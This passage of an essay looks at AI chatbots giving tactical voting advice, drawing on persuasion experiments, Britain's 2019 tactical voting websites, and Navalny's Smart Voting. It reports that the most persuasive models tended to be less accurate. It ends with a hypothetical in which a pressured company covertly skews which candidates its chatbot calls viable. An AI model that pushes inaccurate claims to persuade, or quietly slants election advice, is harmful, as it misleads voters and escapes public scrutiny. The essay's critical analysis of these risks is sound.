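Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These figures measure changes in what people told researchers after a conversation they had agreed to have. In a real campaign, voters would also hear the other side's arguments.

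Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published a companion experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in Science the same month. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Packing the conversation with factual claims was the most effective approach, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

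That last result matters for tactical advice, because "your candidate can't win here" is a factual claim too.

Even so, these experiments are a poor guide to how voters respond to advice they ask for, because the researchers chose the goal and had the chatbot argue for it to people who often disagreed. People may well follow advice they have asked for more readily than they give in to an argument. But a forecast won't change the votes of people who already know their candidate will lose and don't care.

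The trials of BallotBot and Semra Sevi's neutral chatbot don't settle the question, because neither chatbot told anyone whom to vote for. A proper trial, which none of the experiments above ran, would give some voters a tactical recommendation, give others only the polls, and ask both groups afterwards how they voted.

Voting advice applications offer a rough comparison because they have given the same kind of advice to huge numbers of people. One of them, StemWijzer, had more than 9 million users before the 2023 Dutch election. Studies find that these tools affect how people vote, but that the effect depends on how well the result fits the user's existing preferences. If chatbots work the same way, few people will follow an unexpected recommendation, but more will follow a nudge towards an acceptable second choice, which is what tactical advice usually is.

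### Kensington and the tactical voting sites

Tactical voting websites are the closest precedent for an assistant that advises thousands of strangers. Before the British general election of December 2019, several groups that opposed Brexit or the Conservatives ran sites that recommended a party to voters who entered their postcode. Best for Britain, an anti-Brexit campaign, launched one about six weeks before the vote, using a statistical model that combined a large national survey with data on each constituency.

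The tactical voting sites sometimes recommended different candidates in the same seat. Some aimed to stop Brexit and others to stop the Conservatives, and these goals could favour different candidates. The sites also weighted the previous result and new polls differently.

That choice could matter a lot, for example in Kensington, west London, which Labour had won by 20 votes in 2017. In November 2019, about a month before the election, Deltapoll surveyed the constituency for The Observer.

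| Party | 2017 result (%) | November 2019 poll (%) | December 2019 result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 42.2 | 36 | 38.3 |
| Labour | 42.2 | 27 | 38.0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 12.2 | 33 | 21.3 |

Anyone relying on the 2017 result would have told opponents of the Conservatives to vote Labour, while anyone relying on the newer, more local poll would have told them to vote Liberal Democrat. The Conservatives won with 16,768 votes to Labour's 16,618 and the Liberal Democrats' 9,312.

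Labour would have held the seat if 151 Liberal Democrat voters, fewer than one in 60, had backed it instead. For the Liberal Democrats to win, 45 per cent of Labour's voters would have had to switch. Judged by the final result, advice to vote Liberal Democrat was therefore wrong, and it could have lost Labour the seat even if few voters followed it.

It is unclear whether the advice changed the result. Some people probably moved from Labour to the Liberal Democrats because of a website or the poll, while others moved the opposite way for similar reasons, and because ballots are secret, there is no record of either. The poll was public, so voters could have reached the same conclusion without a website. Some Liberal Democrat voters also preferred that party and would have ignored any advice to leave it.

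The poll figures are almost the same as in the earlier three-way example, in which the assistant told a Cole supporter that Birch was probably, but not certainly, ahead of Cole. In Kensington the party in Cole's position finished almost 17 points ahead of the party in Birch's. Voters saw only a party's name on the screen. If they had also seen the date of the poll, they would have had a reason to look again in December, when the Liberal Democrats were doing worse nationally.

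Later elections show voters coordinating on a large scale, but they don't show how much the websites contributed. In the 2024 general election, the Liberal Democrats went from 11 seats to 72 while their vote share rose by less than a point. Tactical voting could explain that result, but so could the collapse of the Conservative vote and the Liberal Democrats' decision to campaign hard in winnable seats.

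The October 2025 Senedd by-election in Caerphilly is a clearer case. Labour had won the seat with 46 per cent of the vote in 2021. A poll during the campaign put Reform UK on 42 per cent, Plaid Cymru on 38 and Labour on 12, but Plaid won with 47 per cent to Reform's 36 and Labour's 11. Plaid's late rise looks like the bandwagon effect that Myatt predicts when everyone sees the same poll. It is weaker evidence for the effect of tactical voting websites, because newspapers had already told voters which party was in second place.

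### One name per district

Smart Voting, which the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny's team ran from 2019, recommended a single candidate in each district. It usually chose whoever seemed most likely to beat United Russia, the governing party, regardless of that candidate's views. In the 2019 Moscow city council elections, 20 of its 45 picks won.

Many of those candidates might have won anyway, since the team deliberately chose strong ones. In *Smart Enough to Make a Difference?*, Turchenko and Golosov (2021) used municipal elections in St Petersburg to try to separate the effect of the endorsement from the strength of the candidate. They estimated that the endorsement added about 7 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. In a district where 40,000 people vote, that would be 2,800 votes, or 14 times the square root of the number of voters.

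No test of chatbots has shown an effect nearly that large on real votes. But Smart Voting had advantages that an assistant lacks. Its followers shared one goal and knew that others were getting the same name, so each could expect others to vote the same way. They were also voting for a compromise candidate under plurality, which is a safe tactic in Slinko and White's sense. An imperfect pick could still work because the endorsement itself helped make the candidate viable.

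The drawback was that voters had to back people they disliked. In the September 2021 parliamentary election, the team endorsed Communists in 137 of the 225 single-member districts, and some liberals objected to voting for a party that often supported the Kremlin.

Navalny's team published its picks only two days before voting began, to leave the authorities little time to disqualify the candidates it recommended. Russian officials accused Apple and Google, which distributed the advice, of interfering in the election and threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. On 17 September, the first day of voting, both companies removed Navalny's app from their Russian stores.

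The government only had to pressure two companies with staff in the country to make the app unavailable in the app stores that weekend. Neither company objected to the advice, and the voters who had wanted it still did. People who already had the app could still open it, and the list spread by other routes.

### Public picks and private answers

In Britain and Russia, tactical voting recommendations were public, so all voters could read the same list, as could the candidates it hurt. A Labour campaigner in Kensington who thought a site had misjudged the seat could point to the 2017 result, complain to the site's operators and warn voters in a leaflet. Reporters could compare several sites. Nobody can check or challenge advice in this way when AI assistants give it in private conversations.

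Tests with invented voters restore some of that openness. The Dutch authority published its findings eight days before the election, early enough for newspapers to warn their readers. Erikson proposes regular independent audits for this purpose and expects journalists to report the results even if few voters read the audits. But an auditor who uses an account with no history will miss any slant that comes from a user's earlier conversations. For tactical advice, an auditor would also have to repeat the test in each district and after each new poll.

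Private conversation with an assistant has benefits that the sites couldn't offer. A postcode tool was built around one goal and recommended the same party to everyone in Kensington, whereas an assistant could have asked each voter how they felt about their second choice. It could also have answered a Conservative who wanted to know whether the Brexit Party was taking votes from Boris Johnson's candidate, a voter the people running the partisan sites had no interest in helping.

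A voter who used one of those sites also knew roughly which side it supported. She could check a rival site and treat any disagreement as a sign that the race was hard to call. Asking a second chatbot is less informative if both rely on the same poll, and a tool with a different name may run on the same model. The voting aid keus.nl, for example, is built on Claude. A minister mentions it in written answers to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026) when considering whether the government should help guarantee the reliability of AI voting aids, and warns that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions.

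Chatbot companies both produce voting advice and deliver it, roles that Navalny's team and the app stores played separately. Most of these companies are American, and Erikson warns that the United States government could use orders or legislation to interfere in elections elsewhere. Some governments will act openly, as Brazil did with its ban. When Apple and Google gave in to pressure in Russia, everyone could see that the app was gone. A chatbot company under similar pressure could keep its product running and change only which candidates it described as having a chance, and its answers would still look ordinary to voters.
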